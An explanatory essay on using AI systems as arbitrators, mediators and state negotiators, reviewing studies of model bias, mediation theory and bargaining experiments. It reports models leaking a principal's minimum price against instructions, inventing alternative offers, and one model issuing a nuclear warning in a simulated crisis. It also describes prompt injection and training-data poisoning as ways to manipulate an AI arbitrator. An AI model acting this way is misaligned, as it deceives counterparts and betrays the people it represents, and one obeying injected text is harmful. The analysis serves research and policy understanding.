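Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by Federico Ast and two colleagues, describes a test of language models on real disputes. The researchers took 99 complaints from customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Randomly selected panels had already decided such claims through Kleros, an online service that recruits jurors from the public. The researchers gave the cases to ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with identical instructions and the decision rules the jurors had used.

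ChatGPT ruled for the customer in 3 of the 99 cases and Claude in 14, which was closer to the human result. Both models ruled for the company in at least 85 cases, so the researchers overstate the difference when they conclude that models can have opposite leanings. Still, a customer was more than four times as likely to win with Claude as with ChatGPT.

They then ran the same cases through the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, which decided 88 of the 99 the same way as its predecessor. Of the other 11, ten changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company and one changed the other way, so the company's share of wins rose from 86 to 95 percent. If each change had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 85 tries.

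Opus 4.8 was stricter than Opus 4.7 about the burden of proof. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the exchange produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that the exchange's defence was weak but held that the customer had not proved the claim. A human arbitrator might reasonably take either view, and the test cannot show which version was more accurate because it only compares their rulings with the jurors' decisions. The researchers also run Kleros, a business that provides panels of human jurors, so they have something to gain if a single AI judge looks unreliable.

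Lawyers in commercial arbitration put a lot of effort into choosing the tribunal, because different arbitrators decide the same case differently. A company that knew which model version favoured it would try to write that version into its contracts, and states would have the same incentive. Suppose A and B learn from tests that one model would give A 55 of the 100 and another would give A 45. Both awards are inside the bargaining range, but the choice of model is worth 10, and A and B would have to bargain over it much as they would over the dispute itself.

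An update could do more damage than a poor choice of model. If the developer replaced the agreed model before the ruling, the new version might make an award outside the bargaining range, such as 63 for A, and B could then have reason to defy it.

Ast and his colleagues suggest large panels of models, perhaps dozens, since each costs little to run. A panel helps only as far as its members make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 80 percent of the time reach a correct majority about 90 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80 percent of the time if they always err on the same cases. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so a panel of thirty could be much less diverse than it looks.

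### Precedent and sympathy in a war-crimes appeal

Researchers have also tested whether a model follows the law more closely than a judge does, using an experiment first designed for people. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave about thirty US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried people accused of committing war crimes in the 1990s. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether legally irrelevant details made the defendant seem sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a weak precedent supported the trial court's decision or went against it.

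Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. But the precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the trial court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons focused on precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and got the opposite result. The precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with law students in the same experiment. The researchers tried to make it rule more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide, and even by telling it to take sympathy into account. It mentioned the sympathetic facts but then treated them as legally irrelevant (*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*,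 2025).

The original experiment spread about thirty judges over four versions of the case, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. But Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, ran a similar test on 299 judges from seven countries and again found little sign that precedent influenced their decisions. The difference between judges and GPT-4o therefore looks real, at least for this kind of case.

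One further experiment has partly replicated the result for the models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described the experiment, where judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

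Posner does not conclude from this that the models are better judges. He thinks good judging sometimes departs from the rules, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench. He also objects that the reasons a model gives may not be what drove its decision. The same was true of the federal judges, who wrote about precedent after apparently deciding on sympathy.

Sympathetic facts can influence newer models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five newer models, including ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on short scenarios adapted from psychology. The models showed less of the halo effect than people do, meaning that one good quality in a person did less to improve the models' assessment of that person's other qualities. But they showed more of the virtuous victim effect than people do, which is the tendency to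 judge someone as morally better because they have been wronged. Results varied significantly between models and between runs, and some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer.

*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) found that models acting as jurors stuck to early impressions and that ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. The researchers had assigned each model a juror's profile, so some of this bias may have come from the profiles. A model told to decide as a judge might behave differently.

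The virtuous victim effect could matter a great deal in a territorial dispute, where both governments usually present themselves as victims of an old wrong. It would favour the side whose suffering was better documented or better told, regardless of the terms of the treaties.

### Territorial claims in different languages

A model may also favor one claimant to a territory before it reads the case file. *This Land is {Your, My} Land (2023)* introduced BorderLines, the first benchmark to test language models on territorial disputes. It asks models the same question in each claimant's language. For example, it asks in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese whether the Spratly Islands belong to China, the Philippines or Vietnam. The researchers scored the models for correctness and for consistency across languages. They found substantial geopolitical bias, and the models recalled different information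 in different languages.

This is a fundamental fault in an arbitrator. Two governments that filed the same evidence in their own languages could get different rulings, and the choice of working language would become another point of dispute.

These results come from models several generations old, so they cannot show how often a 2026 model would change its answer. But larger models tended to do worse on the benchmark, so progress may not have fixed the problem. The benchmark also tests what a model recalls, whereas an arbitrator would have treaties and maps in front of it. A good case file might override a biased memory, or the memory might affect how the model reads the file. The parties could find out quite cheaply by running the candidate model on old boundary cases in both languages and comparing the awards.

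Developers also influence a model's answers. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, argue that private interests shape language models and make them unreliable guides to the meaning of a law. A company that sells its model in a claimant's country has a commercial reason to be careful about how the model describes the disputed border to users there.

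### What a dispute between states adds

The jurors and the models could read the full file for the 99 Lemon complaints, but states often withhold the most important documents. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice asked Britain for its orders to warships that passed through Albanian waters in 1946. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the Court ruled in 1949 without knowing what the orders contained. An AI arbitrator in that position would have to decide who loses when evidence is missing. The two versions of Claude differed on this question, the burden of proof.

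Precedents are also scarce. AI drafting has spread first where cases are numerous and alike. *Fabrication and Delegation*, a speech by the Chief Justice of New South Wales (Bell, 2025), reports that the Frankfurt District Court uses an IBM tool to help with 10,000 to 15,000 air passenger claims a year. The International Court of Justice has had roughly 200 cases since 1947, and few of them are closely alike. The AAA trained a specialised model on its construction awards, but a developer could not do the same with the Court's record. A general model that followed precedent as closely as GPT-4o did might give too much weight to the one old case that happened to look similar.

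States also have the means and motive to cheat. Bell expects fabricated audio and video to be a particular risk in arbitrations between investors and states, because these often involve well-known politicians whose faces and voices are easy to copy. He also describes a forgery that did not need AI, in which a former Kuwaiti minister and four others staged a sham arbitration to make videos of two politicians apparently plotting a coup look genuine. A Geneva court convicted them in 2021, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2023. Once good fakes are common, a government can also dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

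An AI arbitrator can be manipulated in ways that a human cannot. A party could hide instructions to the model in the text of an exhibit, a technique called prompt injection, or plant false documents in a database that the system searches. Much earlier, it could also plant a false fact in the model's training data. Citing research by Google scientists, a speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* said this could take as little as $60 spent on expired web domains, or some edits to Wikipedia entries in Slovak. A government with a claim to an island could spend more than that and begin years before it agreed to arbitrate.

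A party can rehearse its case without cheating. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a simulated decision on its own submissions. The Association offers it to help parties understand how an arbitrator might see their dispute, but a party could also keep revising its brief and rerunning the simulator until the result improved. A government with better AI could test thousands of versions, so a capability gap might affect the award even if both sides trusted the arbitrator and neither lied.

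### Rules written for human judges

The Statute of the International Court of Justice requires its judges to be "persons of high moral character", so states would have to amend it before an AI system could sit on the Court. Arbitration is more flexible, because the parties can specify in the *compromis* (their agreement to arbitrate) who decides. Two governments that both wanted an AI arbitrator could probably name one.

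The trouble would come after the award, if the losing party declared it void because a machine had made it. Argentina declared the Beagle Channel award void, though on other grounds.

Private arbitration gives some idea of what that argument would look like. Under the New York Convention of 1958, national courts enforce arbitral awards from other countries. The law firm Akin Gump warns that a loser could challenge an award drafted with AI on the grounds that it was not "made by arbitrators", or that it violates public policy in the country where the winner wants to enforce it. A human signature reduces the first risk but may not remove it. The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems that help judges or arbitrators apply the law as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements such as data quality and human oversight.

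Using AI without the parties' consent is even riskier, though such use is hard to prove. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a man who had lost an arbitration against a video game company asked a US federal court to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had let AI do his job. According to Bell, LaPaglia's evidence included the arbitrator's remark that he had once used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club, and a ChatGPT response stating that AI had probably written one passage of the award. The court had not ruled when Bell spoke in October 2025.

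*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects to AI judging on grounds of legitimacy. It argues that any computer can produce words, but something more must turn them into a legitimate act of legal interpretation, and that supporters of AI judging have no plausible account of what that is. The objection has more force against courts than against arbitration, because an arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. Two states could in principle give that authority to a model, as they could agree to be bound by a coin toss, but they would still need the losing state's public to see the model's ruling as different from a coin toss.

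### What the safeguards can guarantee

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, an article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, proposes safeguards for both AI-assisted and fully automated arbitration. It would let an AI system decide cases alone only in small pilots, for highly structured disputes of low value and high volume. A boundary dispute meets none of these criteria, so a government applying the same standard would keep AI in an assisting role.

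One safeguard is to freeze the system, so that the model and its settings cannot change between the agreement and the award. This would have prevented the shift between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If the model is open-weight, meaning its parameters are public, each side could hold a copy and check that the tribunal was using the same one, whereas with a closed model both would have to trust the developer. Freezing also preserves any existing bias and lets each party rehearse its arguments against a model that will not change. Even a frozen model may give different answers on different runs unless the parties also fix the settings that control randomness.

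Sealed logs record each step in a form that shows whether anyone later altered it. They would help a losing state check that the tribunal used the agreed version of the model and the agreed documents. But the seal would still be intact if someone had left a step out, and a fully recorded decision can still be wrong. Even a complete record of inputs and outputs would not settle Posner's doubt about whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones.

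Human review is the AAA's main safeguard, and its value depends on how carefully the reviewer works. People tend to defer to a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias, and a reviewer who begins from a fluent draft may never form an independent view. Bell calls letting AI write the first draft "particularly insidious". Arbitrators could reduce this risk by writing down a provisional decision before they see the model's. Singapore's judges are exploring a different approach, in which AI drafts judgments for different outcomes so that the judge can test the reasoning for each. Both approaches use up some of the time that AI was supposed to save. In disputes between states, giving a reviewer real power to change the award would also revive the argument over whose nationals should sit on the tribunal.

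The last safeguard is a right of appeal to a human judge. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer Lat suggests that courts try AI judges in minor cases, such as traffic tickets, if all parties consent and have this right.

States would appeal more often than motorists, because they have more at stake. Suppose the AI arbitrator gives A 58 and B 42, and both expect a human tribunal to split the 100 equally. B expects to gain 8 by appealing, so it will appeal unless doing so costs more than 8. If an appeal costs only 2, the AI's ruling will stand only when it gives A between 48 and 52. A cheap appeal thus corrects most bad awards, but it also leaves the AI arbitrator little room to depart from what the human tribunal was expected to decide.

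## How an AI mediator could find agreements, and what limits it

A mediator cannot impose terms. Unless it brings money or pressure, as the World Bank and the Pope did, it can prevent a war only by changing what the two sides know about each other. An AI mediator would have neither funds nor moral authority, so its value would depend on how well it handles the information each side keeps from the other.

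### Why a secret can block a deal

So far in the example of A and B, both governments have known that each side had an even chance of winning a war. Now suppose each state is either strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. Its rival knows only that it is strong with probability 0.4. If both are strong or both are weak, each still has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 40 to each, as before. A strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.7, which makes war worth 60 to the strong state and 20 to the weak one.

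War always destroys 20, so there is always some division that both sides would prefer to fighting. But the right division depends on the secrets. A strong state that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40 = 52 from a war, so it will refuse an equal split. It would accept 60, but if claiming to be strong were enough to get 60, a weak state would make the same claim. Without communication, even the best fixed division would leave a 40 percent chance of war.

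### How a mediator can use what it hears

In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) worked out the best a mediator can do in this situation. Each side tells the mediator in confidence whether it is strong or weak. The mediator then proposes a division or quits. The two sides fight if the mediator quits or if either side rejects the proposal. The table applies their formulas to the example.

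| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in favour of the strong side three times in four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 three times in eight, and otherwise quits |

The mediator's threat to quit removes a weak state's incentive to lie. A weak state that pretends to be strong does better against a weak opponent. But if the opponent is strong, the mediator will quit five times in eight, leaving the weak state to fight a war worth only 20 to it. The gain and loss cancel out, so a weak state expects 47 whether it lies or not, and the theory assumes that it then tells the truth.

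The mediator also passes on only part of what it knows. A strong state that hears a proposal of 60 can infer that its opponent is weak, and it accepts because war would bring it no more than that. If it hears 50, it can't tell whether its opponent is weak, which would make war worth 60, or strong, which would make war worth 40. Both are equally likely, so war is worth 50 on average and the state has no reason to refuse. If the mediator had revealed the opponent's strength, the state would have refused 50 whenever the opponent was weak.

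Under this scheme, war breaks out only between two strong states, in 10 percent of all disputes. If the two sides instead announced their strength to each other, a strong state would know when it faced a weak one and would hold out for 60. Weak states would then gain more by pretending to be strong, and deterring them would take more wars. The best version of direct talks in which both sides tell the truth leads to war in about 13 percent of disputes.

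An arbitrator that could enforce its rulings would do no better than the mediator. It could order a strong state to accept 57.5 against a weak one, but the mediator's mix of 60 and 50 averages the same, and the risk of war is 10 percent in both cases. Hörner and his co-authors prove that this equivalence holds throughout their model. If they are right, governments that refuse to be bound by an AI system may not be giving up much peace, provided they would confide in one.

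### What the model takes for granted

The mediator in the model is impartial, has no information or money of its own, and cares only about reducing the chance of war. Real mediators often differ from this. Hörner and colleagues point out that a state such as the US has both biases and power when it mediates, though single states make up less than a third of crisis mediators.

Whether a mediator helps also depends on what the parties are hiding, which in this model is how likely they are to win. Other theorists have found that when the parties are instead hiding how much a war would hurt them, a mediator who meets each side separately has no advantage over direct talks.

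The model also ends when the two sides accept a settlement. A strong state that accepted 50 might learn a year later that its opponent had been weak all along and that a war would have been worth 60. That could give it a reason to fight, so the mediator has to keep each side's information confidential for as long as the peace is meant to last.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the mediator can commit to quitting. When both sides say they are strong, the mediator must walk away five times in eight, even though it knows that an equal split would suit them both. If the parties expect it to relent, weak states will claim to be strong, and the mediator will do no better than direct talks. Software might make this commitment more credible than a human mediator, who cannot prove that she would leave, because its designers could fix the odds of quitting in code that both governments had inspected.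 But a random draw could then lead to war, so whoever ran the system would be under great pressure to step in, and a government that anticipated this would not trust the commitment.

Economists have tested the model on laboratory subjects who had to divide a resource, in some sessions with a computer as the mediator. The subjects were more honest with the mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts, but they ended up in conflict just as often. Small departures from honesty barely reduced the players' payoffs but caused considerably more conflict. Even a perfectly programmed mediator would therefore not be enough on its own, because the parties also have to play their part almost perfectly.

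### The price of honest reports

Some wars remain in the example because without them weak states would not tell the truth. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that bargaining over a sale has a similar limit. If a buyer and a seller each know only what the item is worth to themselves, either can walk away, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, then no procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without money from outside.

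In the standard example, the seller's and buyer's values for an item are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, which would produce an average gain of 1/6. But a buyer who would pay 0.8 has reason to report less to get a better price, and the seller has reason to report more. The best procedure that needs no subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4.

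That rule achieves about 84 percent of the possible gains from trade. A gap of *d* between the two values has a probability density of 1 − *d*, so the average gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*). This is 1/6 if every worthwhile trade happens (*d* from 0 to 1) and 9/64 under the rule (*d* from 1/4 to 1). The rule blocks 44 percent of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains. For every worthwhile trade to happen, an outsider would have to contribute 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from all the trades.

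The 84 percent limit comes from the parties' incentives to distort their reports, so even an AI mediator that could find the ideal deal instantly could not raise it. Human mediators may well fall short of that limit, though, and an AI could help mediation get closer to it.

The limit also disappears when one set of terms suits everybody. If states in the example were strong at least half the time, even a strong state would find war too risky and accept an equal split, so neither state would need to reveal anything.

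### If the mediator could check

These results assume that the mediator must take the parties' word, but an AI mediator might not have to. A government could let it examine readiness reports, weapons tests and war plans, then have it report a single conclusion and erase everything else. States usually keep such evidence from each other because showing it can destroy its value. If A proves that it can get past B's air defences, B will repair them. An AI mediator could reduce this risk because its operator can erase the evidence from the computer, whereas a human expert would remember it.

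In the example, a mediator that could verify strength would never need to quit. It could propose 50–50 to equally strong states and 60–40 to unequal ones, and there would be no war. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit would no longer apply, since it concerns values that nobody can check. Inspection might not have to be compulsory, because strong states would want to prove their strength and a state that declined would look weak.

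How much an AI mediator could achieve this way depends on the kind of secret involved. Files can show how many missiles a state has, but they can't prove how many casualties its leader would tolerate, which the leader may not know either. A government would also choose which files to hand over and could fake some of them. The mediator's proposal can itself reveal secrets, because a state that receives a proposal of 40 learns that its rival is strong.

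Both sides would also need proof that nobody had kept a copy of their secrets. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, lets several parties calculate a result from their combined secrets without seeing one another's. This could reduce the need to trust whoever runs the mediator, but it doesn't show that the secrets are true.

A modest version of the idea already exists for ordinary mediation. A presentation published by UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, describes a tool called MAIA that works only from documents the parties upload, runs on private servers and deletes the data after five minutes of inactivity. Professionals check its output before anyone uses it, and it takes no part in the sessions. An operator's promise to delete files might satisfy two companies, but it would not satisfy two hostile armies.

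### Forethought's design for automated negotiation

*Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) introduced a series of proposals for AI tools that could be built soon. One entry in the series, Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, includes a system that puts a neutral AI mediator between the parties' AI delegates.

Each delegate first reads the background documents and asks its own side what it wants. It then chooses a strategy, and checks with its side when it is unsure about an important point. The mediator talks to the delegates, or directly to the people they represent, and does not pass on the private information it hears. It looks for deals that all sides would view favorably and proposes them to the delegates. Each delegate then brings a proposal to its side and explains why it would be difficult to get more. A trusted third party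 would run the mediator, or, where the stakes are higher, the parties would rely on cryptography and open code.

Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes gain by misleading such a mediator, but hopes to make those opportunities rare or hard to recognize. A commenter objected that the theorems, as the commenter understood them, set a minimum on the value that any procedure must waste, so a designer might as well reward complete honesty and accept the loss. The only alternative would be to break the theorems' assumptions, for instance with mind-reading technology. The commenter also suggested making each negotiation part of a longer relationship, in which a party's past statements could count against it. The theorems would still apply to the relationship as a whole, but the loss might be smaller.

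One of the designers replied that the theorems assume rational players, but real players' rationality is limited. If the best lie depends on details that nobody can calculate, people may not bother looking for it. The designer also suggested relying on reputation and bringing more parties and issues into a deal, but admitted that the idea might not work.

The reader's argument is stronger, at least for states. A party with a capable AI delegate could calculate the best lie, so the protection would weaken as delegates improved, and it would weaken first for whichever side had the better one. Reputation is more promising, because neighbouring states negotiate with each other for generations, and a mediator that kept a record of who had misled it would give them a reason to be careful. But keeping that record would prevent the mediator from deleting everything it had heard.

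Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today, and that nobody has solved the problem of getting an AI system to serve a person's real interests instead of pleasing them. It does not claim that governments could use AI mediators now, and it recommends starting with matters such as how to set an office thermostat.

### How well present systems mediate

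The best-known forerunner of an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. The system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it. The experiments involved 5,734 participants. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) reports that in one comparison, 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators, and that participants found the AI's statements clearer.

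That success is fairly narrow, and the task left out the hardest part of mediating between states. The participants had no territory to divide and little reason to lie about their opinions. The system could find wording that people with different views would accept, which is a real part of a mediator's job, but the task didn't test whether it could get them to reveal a secret when doing so would hurt their interests.

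Legal researchers have also compared language models with people on 50 written disputes. Both had to choose a type of intervention and write a message to the parties. Blind evaluators rated the models' choice of intervention as good as or better than the humans' in 62 percent of cases, and their messages as good or better in 84 percent. The disputes existed only as text, so no real parties could accept or reject a settlement.

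Models did much worse in a test by the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on conflict resolution. On 26 June 2025, IFIT gave six models three prompts based on real situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two five-person teams of its researchers then scored each answer from 0 to 10 on ten aspects of professional practice, such as doing due diligence and warning of risks. The average was 27 out of 100. Google Gemini scored highest (37.8), followed by Grok (32.1), ChatGPT (24.8), Mistral (23.3), Claude (22.3) and DeepSeek (20.7).

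The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies tested different things. The legal researchers tested whether a model could write a sensible message in a dispute that had already been described to it. IFIT tested whether a model would behave like a professional, who starts by asking questions, when somebody in a war zone wanted advice. IFIT urges developers to improve their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model follows in every conversation, which suggests that it regards part of the problem as fixable. Its scores come from models that are now more than a year old, and they compare the models' answers with a professional standard, not with human mediators' replies to the same prompts.

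Other tools analyse a negotiation without taking part in it. Mathen and Sharma describe two of them. One searches transcripts for issues nobody has named. The other, the Party Distances Tool, measures how far apart the parties are to map a zone of possible agreement, which is another term for the bargaining range. The tool has to infer this range from what negotiators say. If B insists throughout the talks that it will never take less than 50, the transcript will not show that its real minimum is 40.

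In a better test, researchers would pay pairs of people to bargain over something of value and give each person a secret that affects what that person would get if the talks failed. They should compare a language model with a trained human mediator by counting how often the pairs settled and how often they told the mediator the truth.

### What working mediators want from it

Mediators mostly ask for help with their workload. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop that CSIS held with the Doha Forum for more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The mediators felt the most pressure from the number of actors in modern conflicts and from scattered information. Their teams are often small and short of time, and they lack secure ways to analyse the information they have. Their main worries about AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation.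 Atalan and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios, and building tests specifically for mediation.

Humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups over matters such as access to civilians, have similar priorities. Ma, Su and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 experienced negotiators, who wanted help analysing cases and thinking of options but worried about confidentiality and biased models.

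Jeffrey Seul, a mediator who teaches at Harvard Law School, already uses language models when the parties see the world very differently. He told a Belfer Center session that the models can point out blind spots and suggest options, but he doubts that they can cope with conflicts over sacred values. The theory has the same weakness, because a mediator can blur and trade minimum terms only if the parties have them, and a community that would not trade a holy site for anything has none to confide. Martin Wählisch, who used to lead the UN political department's innovation team, warned the same session that technology companies might unintentionally build their own interests into mediation tools.

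CMI (2025), a Finnish peace mediation organisation, goes further and holds that machines cannot replicate the trust on which mediation depends. Mediators have a professional interest in thinking so, but they also know the work. By trust they partly mean confidence that a mediator will keep secrets and promises, and good engineering might provide some of that. Parties also trust a mediator to notice when an offer would humiliate them or when their delegation no longer speaks for their fighters, and none of the tests so far measures whether an AI can do this.

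### Why neutrality may not persuade

The mediator in Hörner's model knows only what the parties tell it. An AI mediator might know more, for example by analysing satellite images, and might want to warn one side that the other is stronger than it looks. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a mediator who cares only about peace would have trouble getting anyone to believe such a warning.

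A mediator that only wants to avoid war has a reason to tell B that A is strong, whether or not that is true, because B might then concede. B knows this, so it ignores the warning. A mediator that favoured B would be more convincing, since it would advise B to concede only if it thought B would lose. Hörner and colleagues accept that some bias may help when a mediator has its own information.

An AI system trained to produce agreements would have the same credibility problem as Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Unlike with a human mediator, though, the parties could test it on hundreds of past disputes to see whether it exaggerated the other side's strength to get a deal. The results would reassure them only if they believed the system would behave the same way in their own dispute, where the stakes would be far higher. A simpler solution is for each government to rely on its own analysts for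 warnings about the other side's strength and use the shared mediator only for proposals.

### Mediation and the incentive to arm

A state that expects its disputes to end in a settlement may arm itself to get a better one. Adam Meirowitz and his co-authors, including Morelli and Squintani, have modeled this effect. In their model, unmediated peace talks make war less likely once a dispute has begun, but they also encourage states to arm, and the net result can be more war. Mediation of the kind that Hörner describes largely avoids this problem, because a mediator that passes on less precise information also reduces the benefit of being strong.

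The example shows how much depends on the design. The last column of the table shows the difference between what a strong state and a weak one can expect, which is roughly how much a state would give up to become strong.

| How the two sides settle | Chance of war | Reward for being strong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks | 13% | 6.7 |
| Mediator that relies on confidential reports | 10% | 5 |
| Mediator that verifies strength and always gives a strong state 60 against a weak one | 0% | 10 |
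| Mediator that verifies strength but gives the strong state only 50 two times in three | 0% | 3.3 |

An AI mediator that checked the evidence and divided the 100 accordingly would prevent every war in the example, but it would double the reward for arming compared with a mediator that had to rely on what the parties told it. Arming would then be worthwhile for a state that could do it at a cost of 8. A mediator that verified strength but also kept the parties uncertain would prevent the same wars and leave little reason to arm. Strong states would prefer the mediator that only verified strength, because they would expect 56 from it rather than 52, and they would probably have a large say in which one was built.

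## How well AI systems negotiate and handle crises on a state's behalf

An AI delegate, unlike an AI mediator, would serve only one side of a dispute. Before a government uses one, it needs to know how good a deal the delegate is likely to get and what the delegate might do if the talks go badly. Researchers have mostly studied these questions separately. They study deal-making by having models haggle over houses and cars, and behavior in a crisis by putting models in charge of simulated countries.

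### What a delegate has to do

A delegate must understand what its own government wants, including which goals the government would give up to protect others. It must work out what the other side wants, which the other side may be hiding, and use that knowledge to trade one issue against another. It must also stay within its instructions by refusing terms below the government's minimum, keeping that minimum secret, and making no threats the government has not authorised.

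Suppose A and B dispute land and fishing waters worth 100 in total to each. A values the land at 70 and the waters at 30, and B values them the other way around. If they split both equally, each gets 50, but if A takes all the land and B takes all the waters, each gets 70. The treaty that ended the Beagle Channel dispute was a trade of this kind.

Suppose A's delegate learns that B cares most about the waters, so the delegate concedes them while still splitting the land. B gets 85 and A gets 35. Although the delegate read B correctly, A's government should refuse this deal because it expects 40 from war.

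### Bargaining over a house

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and each knew only its own limit. The researchers tested four small OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. Each model played both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had bargained over the same house in an earlier study.

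People typically settled at $230,000, the middle of the range. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, so the seller got none of the gain from the deal. The other two models typically settled at $226,300 and $228,500, which was somewhat better for the seller. In the running example, with A as the seller, A would have got 50 if people had negotiated and between 40 and 47 if the models had. The results were much the same when the two sides exchanged only numbers.

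Three of the four models often revealed the seller's minimum price early in the conversation, against their instructions, which may partly explain the result. This would be a serious failure in an AI negotiating for a government, because once B knows that A will accept 40, B has little reason to offer more.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one side stronger or weaker. A strong seller owned a house in high demand and could wait, while a weak one needed to sell during a recession. The table shows the median price for each.

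| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $232,500 | $232,500 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $235,000 |

None of the four models got a better price for the strong seller than for the weak one, and o4-mini got the strong seller a much worse price. When the researchers left out the description of the house and the prices of neighbouring houses, all four models settled at the same price for both sellers.

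This test is a little harsh on the models because the new instructions changed the seller's story but neither side's price limit, so the bargaining range stayed the same. The instructions also set a target of $225,000 for buyers, which may be why so many opened there. Still, a competent negotiator would push harder against someone who had to sell. A state that relied on one of these models would probably have to write any improvement in its position into the instructions as a higher minimum, since the model would not exploit it unprompted.

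Some of the models also bluffed. o4-mini invented an alternative offer 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people. A failed bluff could be more serious for a government than for a private seller, who only loses a sale, because the government could be committed to a threat that no official had approved.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Testing whether a model can trade across issues requires a negotiation over more than price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) used a car sale in which the buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty. In each trial, the researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials of each version with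 Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The researchers scored each deal for each side from 0 (the point at which it would walk away) to 1 (its ideal outcome). When neither side knew the other's priorities, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's average rose to 0.719 and the seller's fell to 0.402. The buyer's gain is probably not due to chance, but the seller's loss is small enough that it could be. The share of talks that ended without a deal also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

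The model's written reasoning showed that informed negotiators usually understood the information, correctly identifying the other side's main priorities by the middle of the talks. But sellers tended to use what they knew to please the buyer, as A's delegate did with the fishing waters. When the two sides wanted different options, such as different interiors, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave way on the model of car or its interior got almost nothing in return, since the final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from deals in which the buyer gave way. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

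Cosentino and colleagues tried a simple remedy: requiring the model to name something it would give up and something it wanted in return before each offer. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the model could not keep a series of trades working toward the same end. The final deals were no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed negotiators rose from 13 to 20 percent.

It is unclear whether newer models negotiate better. Shah and colleagues conclude that bargaining ability does not improve with better models, but they compared only four small ones. Cosentino and colleagues used a much larger model and repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but both models also date from 2025. Neither study can show how well a 2026 frontier model would negotiate.

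In a simulated nuclear crisis, somewhat newer models showed a similar gap between noticing something and acting on it. Gemini 3 Flash noted that its opponent's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it predicted only another threat. The opponent, GPT-5.2, then issued a final nuclear warning, which a random accident built into the game turned into an all-out attack.

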